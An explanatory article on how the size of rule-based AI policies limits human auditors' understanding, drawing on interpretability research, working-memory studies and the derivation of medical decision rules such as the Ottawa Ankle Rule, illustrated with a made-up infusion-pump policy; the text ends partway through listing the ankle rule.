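# How large a rule-based AI policy can get before human auditors stop understanding it

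## What a rule-based policy is and what an auditor has to understand

A rule-based AI policy chooses an automated system's actions using explicit if-then rules. Engineers write or train such policies for game-playing programs, simulated robots and industrial machines, partly because people can read them. A nurse who reads the rule "if the breathing rate is below 10, stop the pump" knows when the pump will stop and can dispute the rule, whereas a reader can learn almost nothing from a neural network's weights about what the network will do next.

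That advantage shrinks as rules are added. A person can check five rules in a few minutes but cannot check five thousand by reading them. Somewhere in between, an auditor (anyone whose job is to check the policy) stops understanding it. Where this happens depends partly on the size of the policy and partly on what the auditor has to do with it.

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) writes a policy as a function π: S → A, where S is the set of all situations (or "states") the system can encounter and A is the set of all actions it can take. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which this function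 runs. The system observes its state, the policy gives an action, the system carries it out and receives a reward, and a new state follows. For an audit, it matters that the policy gives an action in every possible situation, including those nobody had in mind when writing it, and that its earlier actions help produce the situations it encounters later.

### Rule lists, rule sets, trees and tables

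*RuleMatrix* (2018), which presents a visual tool for reading models as rules, lists decision tables, decision trees, rule sets and decision lists as the typical forms of rule-based models. All four combine conditions, which are single tests such as "oxygen saturation below 90%", into rules that end in an action. They differ in how a reader finds the rule that applies. In a decision list, the reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule whose conditions hold. In a rule set, each rule stands alone, so the reader can check them in any order. A decision tree starts with one test and branches on each answer until it reaches a leaf, which holds an action. Each path from the top to a leaf is one rule. A decision table is a grid that gives an action for each combination of conditions.

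A hypothetical hospital pump delivers an opioid painkiller and can raise, hold or stop the dose. Opioids slow breathing, so the pump's policy has to balance pain relief against safety. The thresholds in this example are made up.

| | As a rule list | As a rule set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the breathing rate is below 10 a minute, stop | If breathing is below 10, stop |
| 2 | If the dose rose in the last 15 minutes, hold | If breathing is 10 or more and the dose rose in the last 15 minutes, hold |
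| 3 | If the pain score is above 6, raise | If breathing is 10 or more, the dose did not rise in the last 15 minutes and pain is above 6, raise |
| 4 | If oxygen saturation is below 90%, stop | If breathing is 10 or more, the dose did not rise in the last 15 minutes, pain is 6 or less and oxygen is below 90%, stop |
| 5 | Otherwise, hold | If breathing is 10 or more, the dose did not rise in the last 15 minutes, pain is 6 or less and oxygen is 90% or more, hold |

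The two columns give the same action in every situation, but the list uses 4 conditions and the set uses 14. The five rows are also the five leaves of a decision tree that checks breathing, then the last rise, then pain, then oxygen. A full decision table would need 16 entries, because four yes-or-no conditions combine in 16 ways.

The list is shorter because each rule omits the condition that none of the rules above it applied. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, show the effect with rules for predicting flight delays. A rule about evening departures from large hubs, if placed below a rule about winter snow, applies only to those departures when it is not snowing in winter. Rule 4 of the pump likewise has four conditions, although only one is written out.

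Rules in a rule set can conflict. Suppose an engineer copied the five short rules from the left column and labeled them a rule set. A patient with a pain score of 8 and oxygen at 86% would satisfy both rule 3 and rule 4, but the pump can't raise and stop the dose at once. According to Yang and van Leeuwen, methods that learn rule sets commonly settle such conflicts by ranking the rules on accuracy or a similar score. The ranking does not appear in the printed rules, so the resulting dependence between rules is even harder to trace than in a list. One solution is to write the rules so that exactly one applies in any situation. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) imposes this requirement on a rule program that selects among lower-level skills, so that every choice can be traced to a single rule. The right column of the table also meets the requirement, but is longer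 as a result. A tree meets it automatically, though some paths include conditions that are needed only to keep the tree well formed.

### Where the rules come from

The oldest way to get a rule-based policy is to write it by hand. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) wrote a three-rule controller this way for hot steel rolling, in which a mill flattens a heated slab over several passes. The controller takes 80% of the largest permitted reduction until the slab is near its target thickness, waits 10 seconds between passes, and looks up the rolling speed in a six-level table of temperature errors. They then had a large language model write and revise controllers using feedback from a simulator, and the best scored 55.5, against 41.0 for the hand-written rules. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave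 coding agents the source code of simulated environments and let them write decision rules as executable programs. With no reinforcement learning on the task, these programs matched or beat conventionally trained policies.

A second route is to learn the rules directly. SYMPOL, described in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), trains a decision tree with the kind of training normally used for neural networks. The auditor then reads the same tree that earned the reward in training. These trees can stay fairly small. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports an average of about 50 nodes, counting both tests and leaves, after redundant branches are removed.

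Distillation, the third route, starts from a network that already performs well. In the method of Bastani and colleagues, the network first plays the task while a program records each situation and the action the network chose. The program fits a tree to these examples. The tree then plays, gets into situations of its own, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each; the program adds these to the examples and fits a new tree. Situations in which a wrong action could cost the most count more heavily. After several rounds the best tree wins. Trees of this kind can be large. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, let theirs grow to 1,024 leaves, and remark that such trees are often too big for reliable human understanding even though every rule is explicit. (Theirs earned roughly the network's reward on most tasks and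 about half of it on two simulated legged robots.)

Distillation leaves two policies, the original network and the tree distilled from it, and the auditor needs to know which one runs the machine. If the tree does, the auditor is reading the policy that makes the decisions. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), a short logic program extracted from a network performs a small task at least as well as the network did, and could replace it. If the network stays in control, the tree is a surrogate, which only imitates the policy in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between explanations that approximate a model and models that are their own exact explanation. Surrogates are common, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 17 works in which a decision tree is a surrogate and 10 in which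 it is the learned policy itself.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes measured fidelity from functional equivalence, which requires a surrogate and the model it imitates to agree on every input in the domain. Most audits will have only measured fidelity, which depends on the cases tested. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), which tested surrogates that imitate a model around a single case, found that the same surrogate may score differently on test cases from a different distribution. A tree that agreed with the pump's network in 99% of ordinary hours could still disagree in most of the hours when a patient was short of oxygen.

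### The jobs of an audit

"Understanding" a policy covers several abilities, and a person can have one without another. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, defined three tasks for experiments on rule sets: predicting the system's recommendation, verifying that a stated recommendation is consistent with the rules, and deciding whether a recommendation's correctness changes when one observation changes. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked people to predict a network's output and to change it by altering one input, both with and without a surrogate tree on the screen. Without the tree, the tasks also test memory. An audit may also require someone to find a faulty rule or explain what the policy does as a whole.

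| Job | Question about the pump | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace one decision | Breathing 14, no rise in the last 15 minutes, pain 8, oxygen 95%. What does the pump do? | It raises the dose (rule 3) |
| Confirm a stated decision | Breathing 12, dose rose ten minutes ago. The log shows "hold". Is that right? | Yes (rule 2) |
| Answer a what-if question | The first patient's pain falls to 5. Does the action change? | Yes, from raise to hold |
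| Recall the policy | Without the page: what happens at a breathing rate of 9? | The pump stops |
| Find a faulty rule | Does any rule give a dangerous action? | Yes: rule 3 can raise the dose of a patient with low oxygen |
| Describe the whole | When does the pump raise the dose? | When breathing is 10 or more, the dose has not risen in 15 minutes and pain is above 6, whatever the oxygen level |

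An auditor can answer tracing, confirming and what-if questions by applying the rules as written, but detecting a fault also requires a view of what the system ought to do. Lage and colleagues deliberately excluded such views by using rules about the meals and medicines of fictional aliens, which no participant could know anything about. A correct answer therefore meant only that a recommendation followed from the rules. An auditor who checks only this can approve a harmful action. For example, if the pump's log shows "raise" for a patient with a pain score of 8 and oxygen at 86%, the action is harmful but consistent with the policy.

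A policy can also be faulty without any single line being wrong. Siboni and colleagues used an automated audit to prove key safety properties for all 174 controllers their language model had written. But the best controller stalled under operating conditions outside the range it was developed for. Neither its score nor the proved properties revealed this, because the specifications did not require the controller to keep making progress.

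### Following one decision and taking in the whole

Researchers who write about readable models usually call the basic requirement simulatability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) starts from the strict idea that a person can "contemplate the entire model at once", then suggests testing whether a person can take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A decision tree can pass this test without meeting the strict idea, because it can have many nodes while the path from top to leaf stays short. Lipton therefore proposes two senses of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation behind a single output.

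The number of rules in a tree grows much faster than the work of tracing one case through it. A balanced tree with d tests before each action has 2^d leaves, each of which is a rule. With ten tests it has 1,024 leaves, the maximum that Ringer and Tokic allowed, and a person can still trace a case by hand. An eleventh test adds one step to the tracing but doubles the number of rules to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that tracing has a limit too, because a person cannot carry out the computation in a deep tree, even though a computer can always list the tests behind an action.

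Even with only five rules, a person can understand the pump in one sense and not the other. Tracing the rules for any patient takes at most four tests, but someone who can do this may still wrongly believe that the pump always stops when oxygen falls below 90%, because rule 4 suggests this when read on its own. When oxygen is low, the other three conditions can combine in eight ways. The pump stops in five of them, holds in two and raises the dose in one. Four of the five stops come from rule 1 and only one from rule 4. A nurse could trace every patient on a ward correctly and keep the wrong belief, as long as no patient had low oxygen together with severe pain or a recent rise. To find the exception, someone has to compare rule 4 with the rules above it, which tracing doesn't require unless such a patient turns up. Moving rule 4 to second place would make the pump stop whenever oxygen is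 low, without changing the wording of any rule.

A careful auditor can write out all 16 situations that four yes-or-no conditions produce, but twenty conditions produce 1,048,576. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) says that lists of more than about ten rules can become surprisingly daunting, though it offers this as background and not as a measurement. Lipton is less specific about the number because "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that human capacity limits the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. Given that limited capacity, Lipton denies that rules or trees are interpretable in themselves, because an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

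### Clinical decision rules as evidence

Kohler and colleagues note that studies with human readers are expensive, but medicine has a long record of people working with short explicit rules. *Methodologic Standards for the Development of Clinical Decision Rules in Emergency Medicine*, from Ian Stiell's group at the University of Ottawa, defines a clinical decision rule as a decision-making tool that comes from original research, rather than expert consensus, and uses three or more variables. *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol*, a plan for testing a neck-injury rule in hospitals, gives the same definition, in which the variables come from the patient's history, the physical examination or simple tests.

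The Ottawa Ankle Rule is a typical case. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, an injured ankle warrants an X-ray if the patient has pain or tenderness at particular points on the inner ankle bone or the corresponding points on the outer one, or if the patient could bear weight neither just after the injury nor for four steps in the emergency department. The rules in this set all lead to the same action, so they cannot conflict, but clearing a patient means checking that none of them applies.

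*Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes directive rules, which recommend a test or treatment, from assistive rules, which only estimate a probability. One of its examples uses four facts about a surgical patient, such as sex and smoking, to estimate the risk of nausea, and leaves the decision to the doctor. Directive rules are closer to an AI policy, which must always end in an action.

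Medicine is a useful example because its decision rules are short and written down, their users are experts, and researchers have studied the rules since at least the 1980s. This research covers more than the rules' accuracy. *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, a systematic review, collects tests of what clinicians know about the rules and surveys of what keeps clinicians from using them.

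Clinicians and auditors use rules differently, though. A clinician applies a rule to one patient at a time, often from memory and in a hurry. Ideally, other people have already tested the rule on new patients, and if it gives an odd answer, the patient's condition may reveal the problem. An auditor has only the written rule and has to judge whether it is sound for situations that have not happened yet. Medical experience is therefore most relevant to how well people trace and recall a rule and whether they follow it, and much less relevant to whether they can find a fault in it.

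Medicine is also an awkward guide to how large a policy can get. Clinicians may forget a rule that an auditor could work through with the text and a few hours. But they may also use the same few rules for years, while an auditor seeing a policy for the first time has had no such practice. Clinical rules are also short by design. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* lists being concise and easy to use among the standards a rule should meet. Medicine therefore offers plenty of experience with rules that have a handful of conditions, but very little with trees that have several hundred leaves.

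## How to measure the size of a policy

Anyone who wants to limit the size of a policy must first decide what to count. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that researchers write very little about the complexity of readable models and usually estimate it roughly from size. How they measure size also depends on the type of model, and they use depth for a tree and the number of conditions for a rule, for example.

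The choice matters even for the pump, although its rule list, rule set and decision tree all give the same action for every patient.

| Measure | Rule list | Rule set | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, or leaves | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Conditions written out | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Conditions in the longest rule (for the tree, its depth) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Distinct inputs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Intermediate concepts | 0 | 2 | 0 |
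| Pairs of rules whose written conditions can hold together | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions to read for one decision | 1 to 4 | 1 to 14 | 1 to 4 |

### Rules, conditions and inputs

The easiest measure is the number of rules. Ringer and Tokic use the equivalent for trees, the number of leaves, because it doesn't depend on coding style, such as variable names or formatting. Changing the order of the tests can change the count, though. If the pump's tree tested oxygen first, it would have to repeat the other three tests on both sides and would need eight leaves instead of five for the same behavior. A training program can also add leaves that the task doesn't require. Ringer and Tokic's tree for CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, grew far larger than necessary when the settings allowed it. Some extra leaves are easy to remove before counting, because merging two neighboring leaves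 with the same action doesn't change any decision.

A count of rules also ignores how long they are. *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (2020) describes an "interpretability index" that adds up the conditions in all the rules:

Int = Σ length(r), summed over every rule r

Despite the name, a higher value means a harder policy. The index is 4 for the pump's list and 14 for its rule set. The 4 is misleadingly low because it leaves out the conditions that a list implies but doesn't state. In a list of n one-condition rules followed by an "otherwise", writing out those conditions raises the total from n to n(n + 3)/2. That gives 14 for the pump, where n is 4, and 230 for a list of 20 such rules.

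A policy of fourteen rules with one condition each has the same index as a policy of two rules with seven conditions each. *Max-width*, one of the measures in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), counts the conditions in the longest rule, so the first policy scores 1 and the second scores 7. But a single long rule sets the score for the whole policy, even if 200 other rules are short.

The number of distinct inputs is a count of the facts about the patient that can affect the dose, but it leaves out the thresholds. The pump makes one yes-or-no check on each of four inputs, which gives 2^4 = 16 situations. With three thresholds per input, each input could fall into any of four ranges, which would give 4^4 = 256 situations. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) lists the number of values per input as a separate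 source of complexity, alongside the number of inputs, the number of rules, the length of the longest rule and the overlap between rules.

Their experiment also shows that these counts can miss a large effect of layout. In it, 338 people answered questions about the same 18 rules with eight inputs. One group read the rules as ordinary text, and three other groups saw each input in its own column. On one type of question, the columns cut the average answer time by about 19 seconds, from a little over 40, and accuracy hardly changed. No measure of the rules' size could have predicted this difference, because the rules were the same for every group.

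### Intermediate concepts and overlap

The pump's rule set has two intermediate concepts, which are combinations of conditions that more than one rule uses. The first, "breathing is 10 or more and the dose did not rise in the last 15 minutes", appears in rules 3, 4 and 5. The second adds "pain is 6 or less" to the first and appears in rules 4 and 5. An engineer could name the first combination "ready for a change" and define it once. The five rules would then contain 11 conditions instead of 14, and the definition would contain two more.

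Shortening the rules this way may not help the reader, who now has to look up or remember what "ready for a change" means. Counting conditions gives this phrase the same weight as "oxygen is below 90%", although it takes more checking. Lage and colleagues therefore counted intermediate concepts separately from the length of the rule set and the number of repeated conditions.

Two rules overlap if one situation can satisfy both. *How do I fool you?* (2019), a paper about misleading explanations, measures overlap as the number of extra rules that apply to a case. If the pump's short rules formed a set, a patient who satisfied both rule 3 and rule 4 would add one to the count. The count includes only recorded cases, so an overlap that never occurs in the data adds nothing. An auditor also has to look for conflicts in unrecorded situations, and can do so by comparing the rules in pairs.

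A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the pump's five short rules have ten. The four pairs that include "otherwise" cannot conflict, because that rule applies only when no other does. In each of the other six pairs, both rules can apply at once, and the actions differ in every pair except rules 1 and 4, which both stop the pump. As a result, 10 of the 16 situations would produce contradictory instructions.

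To check a pair of rules, the auditor looks for an input on which their conditions cannot both be true, such as pain above 6 in one and pain of 6 or less in the other. If there is none, both rules can apply to the same case, and the auditor has to compare their actions.

Comparing pairs of rules does not reveal gaps, which are situations that no rule covers. Without "otherwise, hold", the pump would have no action for a patient with normal breathing, mild pain, good oxygen and no recent rise, who may well be the most common kind of patient on the ward. *How do I fool you?* has a separate measure for this called cover, the number of recorded cases that satisfy at least one rule. Cover cannot reveal a gap in a situation that nobody has recorded.

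### The cost of tracing and the cost of reading

Tracing one case through a full binary tree of depth d takes work proportional to d, while reading the whole tree takes work that grows with its 2^d leaves. The table shows how quickly the difference grows with depth. Its last two columns apply to a rule set with as many rules as the tree has leaves.

| Depth (d) | Tests to trace one case | Leaves (2^d) | Conditions if each rule stands alone (d × 2^d) | Pairs of rules |
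|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 160 | 496 |
| 7 | 7 | 128 | 896 | 8,128 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 523,776 |

The leaves of a decision tree cannot overlap, so an auditor who keeps the policy as a tree doesn't need to compare pairs of rules. Rules that someone extracts from the tree and then edits one by one may overlap.

Most trees are not full. The pump's tree has a depth of 4 but only five leaves, because three of its four tests lead straight to an action on one side. A tree of depth d has between d + 1 and 2^d leaves, so a tree of depth 10 can have anywhere from 11 to 1,024. Depth limits how many tests an auditor has to follow to trace one decision, but it is a poor measure of the size of the whole tree.

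Depth can also exaggerate the work of tracing a typical case. If all 16 situations were equally common, tracing the pump's decision would take 1.875 tests on average, because half the situations end at the first test. But on a real ward, few patients breathe fewer than ten times a minute, and a patient with no problems needs all four tests. An estimate of tracing work therefore has to weight each path by how often the system follows it.

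Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, measure tracing more finely by counting the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one input. At each branch point in a tree, the program fetches a value from memory, checks whether the current node is a leaf, and makes the comparison that selects a branch. In their example a path of depth 5 takes 17 operations and a path of depth 10 takes 32. Both figures fit the formula

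operations = 3d + 2

Of the 3d + 2 operations, 3d occur at the branch points and two at the leaf, where the program checks that it has reached a leaf and presumably fetches the answer. Slack and colleagues count memory fetches as arithmetic operations and the checks and comparisons as boolean ones. That gives d + 1 arithmetic operations and 2d + 1 boolean ones, or 6 and 11 for the shorter path and 11 and 21 for the longer. The pump takes between 5 operations in total, for a patient with slow breathing, and 14, for a patient who reaches the oxygen test.

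Within a single tree, the formula ranks cases in the same order as depth does. It is useful for comparing a tree with a model that has no depth, such as a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. But the formula counts every operation equally, even though multiplying 34 by −0.21, as one of the logistic regression questions required, takes most people longer than seeing whether 34 is above 20. It also counts checking each node to see whether the tree ends there, which a person can see at once in a drawing. Even so, participants' accuracy on trees fell as the operation count rose.

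Slack and colleagues also mention cyclomatic complexity, which software engineers use to measure whole programs. It counts the independent paths through the code. For a tree of yes-or-no tests, it equals the number of tests plus one, which is the number of leaves.

### Scoring 40,000 policies without a reader

Kohler and colleagues used a computer to measure how hard a policy is to trace and how hard it is to read in full. They distilled neural networks into about 40,000 policies: roughly 35,000 for classic control tasks such as balancing a pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari video games. The policies included decision trees, small neural networks and linear models, which add up weighted inputs. They then "unfolded" each policy, rewriting it as a plain Python program that performs one operation after another. They used the time the program takes to choose an action to measure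 the difficulty of tracing, and the program's size in bytes to measure the difficulty of reading the whole policy.

The rewriting matters because ordinary software hides much of a model's computation. A standard library can compute an entire neural network layer with one call to a fast matrix routine, so a network that performs hundreds of multiplications might seem as quick and as short as a tree with a handful of tests, although a person would have to do each multiplication separately. In an unfolded program, every operation is written out and adds to the program's length and running time.

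A hypothetical robot has 17 sensor readings and 6 motors. A balanced tree with 64 leaves contains 63 tests, but the program runs only six of them for any one decision. A linear policy has 17 × 6 = 102 weights, and a network with two hidden layers of 16 units has 624. Both use all their weights for every decision. Measuring size by running time therefore favors the tree much more than measuring it by length does.

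The scores broadly agreed with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to follow than neural networks. But no type of policy, whether tree, linear model or small network, gave the best balance of simplicity and return on every task. Simpler policies also didn't always have lower returns. An auditor therefore can't assume that a tree will be the most readable policy that performs well enough.

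Kohler and colleagues didn't test any people, so their measures can rank two policies but don't show at how many bytes a reader gets lost. A higher byte count can even make a program easier to read, as when a variable is renamed from "x3" to "oxygen_saturation". Ringer and Tokic acknowledge a similar problem with counting leaves, since a large tree with clear attributes may be more readable than a small one without them. They say that only user studies can show which measures match human understanding.

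### How much a person can hold in mind

The evidence that smaller models are easier to understand is mixed. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) calls the results limited and conflicting, partly because researchers have not clearly separated different kinds of interpretability. Most studies that favor simpler models looked at whether people could follow the model's form. When readers drew on their own knowledge, short explanations sometimes did worse, and in a 1993 study experts found some explanations too short to fit their experience.

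Psychologists have looked for a limit in working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. The most famous estimate comes from Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, though Miller suspected that the many sevens were only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". The firmer finding was that immediate memory depends on the number of familiar units, or chunks, and very little on how much information each contains. People could repeat back about nine binary digits and about five one-syllable words, even though each word carries far more information.

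People can therefore remember more by building larger chunks. *The Magical Number Seven* reports that Sidney Smith taught people to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5. After five or ten minutes of study, they could recall longer strings, but the gain was smaller than expected, apparently because they had to stop and translate. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was almost automatic and could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. Intermediate concepts probably work similarly. "Ready for a change" may be a single chunk for a nurse who has used the pump for a year, while a new auditor still has to think about breathing and the last dose.

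Cowan's review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), puts the capacity of short-term memory at three to five chunks. This limit appears when people cannot rehearse the material or combine it into larger units. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a continuing debate about how to define and measure the resource behind this limit.

An auditor often has to relate several facts as well as remember them. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested this ability with statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. The participants were 30 academics used to interpreting such data, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005). They looked at bar graphs and completed sentences describing interactions among two to five made-up variables. Because the variables were unfamiliar,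 the participants could not group the information into chunks. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five the participants did no better than chance.

These limits matter less when the policy is on paper, because the reader doesn't have to hold all the rules in memory. Someone tracing a tree only has to remember the current test and their place in the tree. *Planning Following Stroke*, which uses Halford's theory to study planning, calls this segmentation, which means dividing a complex task into simpler parts and dealing with them one after another. It also describes conceptual chunking, which combines several variables into one but hides how they relate. For example, a speedometer shows a car's speed as one value but doesn't show how speed depends on distance and time. The phrase "ready for a change" has the same drawback, because the nurse can't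 tell from it whether slow breathing or a recent rise is preventing a higher dose.

Having the policy on paper doesn't remove every limit. Halford's participants had the graphs in front of them and still failed with five variables, because they had to consider all the variables together. The question "does the pump always stop when oxygen is low?" involves all four of the pump's conditions. An auditor can divide it into parts by tracing the low-oxygen situations one at a time, which replaces a hard mental task with a longer written one. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warns that people who exceed their capacity may switch to a simpler version of the task that leaves something out. An auditor would make this mistake by concluding from rule 4 alone that the pump always stops when oxygen is low.

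### The shortest description of a policy

A long policy may have a short description. Suppose one rule stops the pump when oxygen is low and pain is severe, and another stops it when oxygen is low and pain is mild. If pain is always either severe or mild, the two rules are equivalent to a single rule that stops the pump when oxygen is low. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) defines a concept's Boolean complexity as the number of feature mentions in the shortest logical formula equivalent to it. The original rules mention oxygen twice and pain twice, but the shortest equivalent formula mentions only oxygen, once, so their Boolean complexity is 1.

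The same calculation works for each action of the real pump. The pump stops in 9 of the 16 situations, and listing them with four features each takes 36 mentions. The shortest formula takes only four mentions. It says the pump stops if breathing is below 10, or if three conditions hold together, namely no recent rise, pain of 6 or less and oxygen below 90%. "Hold" also needs four mentions, and "raise" needs three. These lengths measure how hard it is to describe when the pump takes each action, which neither the number of rules nor the depth of the tree measures.

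Feldman tested whether complexity in this sense predicts how well people learn. Participants saw drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. They had 10 to 20 seconds, depending on the concept, to study which ones belonged to a new species and which did not, and then classified every amoeba from memory. Across 41 types of concept, they made more mistakes on those whose shortest formula was longer. For six types that psychologists had studied since 1961, the shortest formulas had lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matched the known order of difficulty.

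People also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labeled as the species. This effect and Boolean complexity together explained about half the variation in performance. The participants learned from examples, whereas an auditor has the written rules and does not have to memorize them. But an auditor who wants to describe what a whole policy does still has to find a short formula. Feldman notes that finding the shortest one is computationally intractable, so in practice even a computer must use approximate methods.

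## How medicine builds and validates short decision rules

Medical researchers build a short decision rule by starting with a long list of facts that might matter and keeping a few of them. They seldom need to find the shortest formula for a policy that already exists. For the Ottawa Ankle Rule, researchers recorded 32 facts about each injured patient, and doctors who use the rule today need only four answers.

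In *Methodologic Standards for the Development of Clinical Decision Rules in Emergency Medicine*, Ian Stiell and George Wells judge a decision rule by six questions: whether anyone needs it, whether its developers derived it soundly, whether it works on new patients, whether it changes what doctors do, whether it saves money, and how it will spread. Cowley and colleagues organize their review of standards around the six corresponding stages. This process produces short rules, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with how much a reader can understand.

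### One narrow decision

Developers first have to show that doctors make a decision inefficiently or inconsistently. The decision to X-ray an injured ankle met this requirement. Only about 15% of patients who come to an emergency department with an ankle injury have a significant fracture, according to *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* (Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani, 2006), yet doctors X-rayed almost all of them. Cowley and colleagues point out that most of those doctors already thought a fracture highly unlikely. Before deriving a rule, Stiell examined how two large university hospitals used ankle X-rays (*A study to develop clinical decision rules for the emergency department*, 1991).

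A rule for a single decision can be short because the doctor handles everything else. The ankle rule covers a choice between two actions for one kind of patient, whereas an AI policy has to specify an action for every situation the system can encounter.

A medical rule can depend on conditions that it doesn't list. Carmelli, Grock and colleagues (2018) give several examples in *The Nitty-Gritty of Clinical Decision Rules*. PERC, a rule for excluding a blood clot in the lung, applies only to patients whose estimated risk is already below 15%. The Centor score for strep throat applies only if the throat has been sore for less than three days. These limits don't usually count toward the rule's length, but a doctor who forgets one can follow the rule perfectly and still get a wrong answer.

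PERC also gives no instruction for patients who fail it. A negative result lets the doctor stop looking for a clot, but a positive one means only that PERC has not ruled one out. Carmelli and colleagues call this a one-way rule. Every patient over 50 with chest pain is positive, and many of them need no test for a clot. An AI policy must specify an action for these patients too, so an engineer turning PERC into a policy would have to write those instructions.

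### Few fractures, few conditions

*A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992) describes how researchers developed the first version of the ankle rule. After a pilot with 155 patients, emergency physicians examined 750 adults and recorded 32 standardized findings for each patient before the X-ray. The researchers then used recursive partitioning, among other methods, to identify findings associated with fractures. This method splits the patients on one finding, splits the resulting groups on another, and continues until most groups contain either nearly all the fractures or almost none. Programs grow decision trees in much the same way.

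The X-rays showed 70 significant ankle fractures, and this number limits the rule more than the number of patients does. If researchers test many findings against few fractures, some findings will match by luck. The resulting rule is overfitted, meaning it works on the patients it came from but does worse on others. Cowley and colleagues report a rule of thumb of at least ten cases of the outcome for each candidate predictor. That would allow seven candidates for the 70 ankle fractures and three for the 32 midfoot fractures in the same study. The researchers tried 32 candidates, so they needed new patients to check which matches were luck. The rule of thumb is uncertain, since some simulations gave acceptable results with fewer than ten cases per predictor, while in another, rare predictors needed 20 or more.

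A shortage of fracture cases helps keep the ankle rule small. Distillation largely removes this limit, because the network can label as many cases as the simulator has time to produce. A distilled tree could therefore reach a thousand leaves without running short of cases, and each extra branch may reflect something the network really does.

### Agreement between observers

A finding may predict fractures well and still be useless in a rule, because two doctors who examine the same ankle disagree about it. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

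κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of patients on whom the two observers agree, and p_e is the share on whom they would agree by chance, given how often each reports the finding. Suppose two doctors examine 100 ankles and each finds 30 tender. They agree that 20 are tender and 60 are not, so p_o is 0.80. Chance alone would give 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, which makes kappa 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. Their 80% agreement is therefore only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

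Core EM, a teaching site for emergency medicine, puts the cutoff in the ankle study at a kappa of 0.6. With the same number of tender ankles, the two doctors would have to agree on 84 patients to reach that cutoff. It shortens a rule by removing findings that doctors read differently, even if they predict fractures well.

Doctors can still disagree about the result of the whole rule, because a disagreement about one tender spot can change whether the rule calls for an X-ray. *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) reports that the kappa for interpreting the original rules in 116 patients was 0.56 for the ankle and 0.69 for the midfoot.

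Most conditions in a machine's policy would easily pass a filter for agreement between observers. For example, everyone who reads the sensor will agree on whether oxygen is below 90%. The hypothetical pump's pain score is different because a person has to supply it, but the other three conditions would pass. Requiring observers to agree therefore shortens an AI policy much less than it shortens a medical rule.

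Cowley and colleagues recommend using findings that clinicians can easily observe where they work, and suggest interviewing clinicians about whether the proposed predictors are credible. They also suggest dropping findings that closely track others and combining similar ones. Combining findings shortens the written rule more than it reduces the work of applying it. For example, tenderness "at the back edge or tip" of an ankle bone is one condition, but the doctor has to press in both places.

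### The ankle rule as a policy

The ankle rule applies when a patient has pain near the ankle bones. Written as a rule list, the current version has five lines:

1. If the outer ankle bone is tender at its back edge or tip, X-ray.
2. If the inner ankle bone is tender at its back edge or tip, X-ray.
3. If the patient could bear weight just after the injury, do not X-ray.
4. If the patient can take four steps in the emergency department, do not X-ray.
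5. Otherwise, X-ray.

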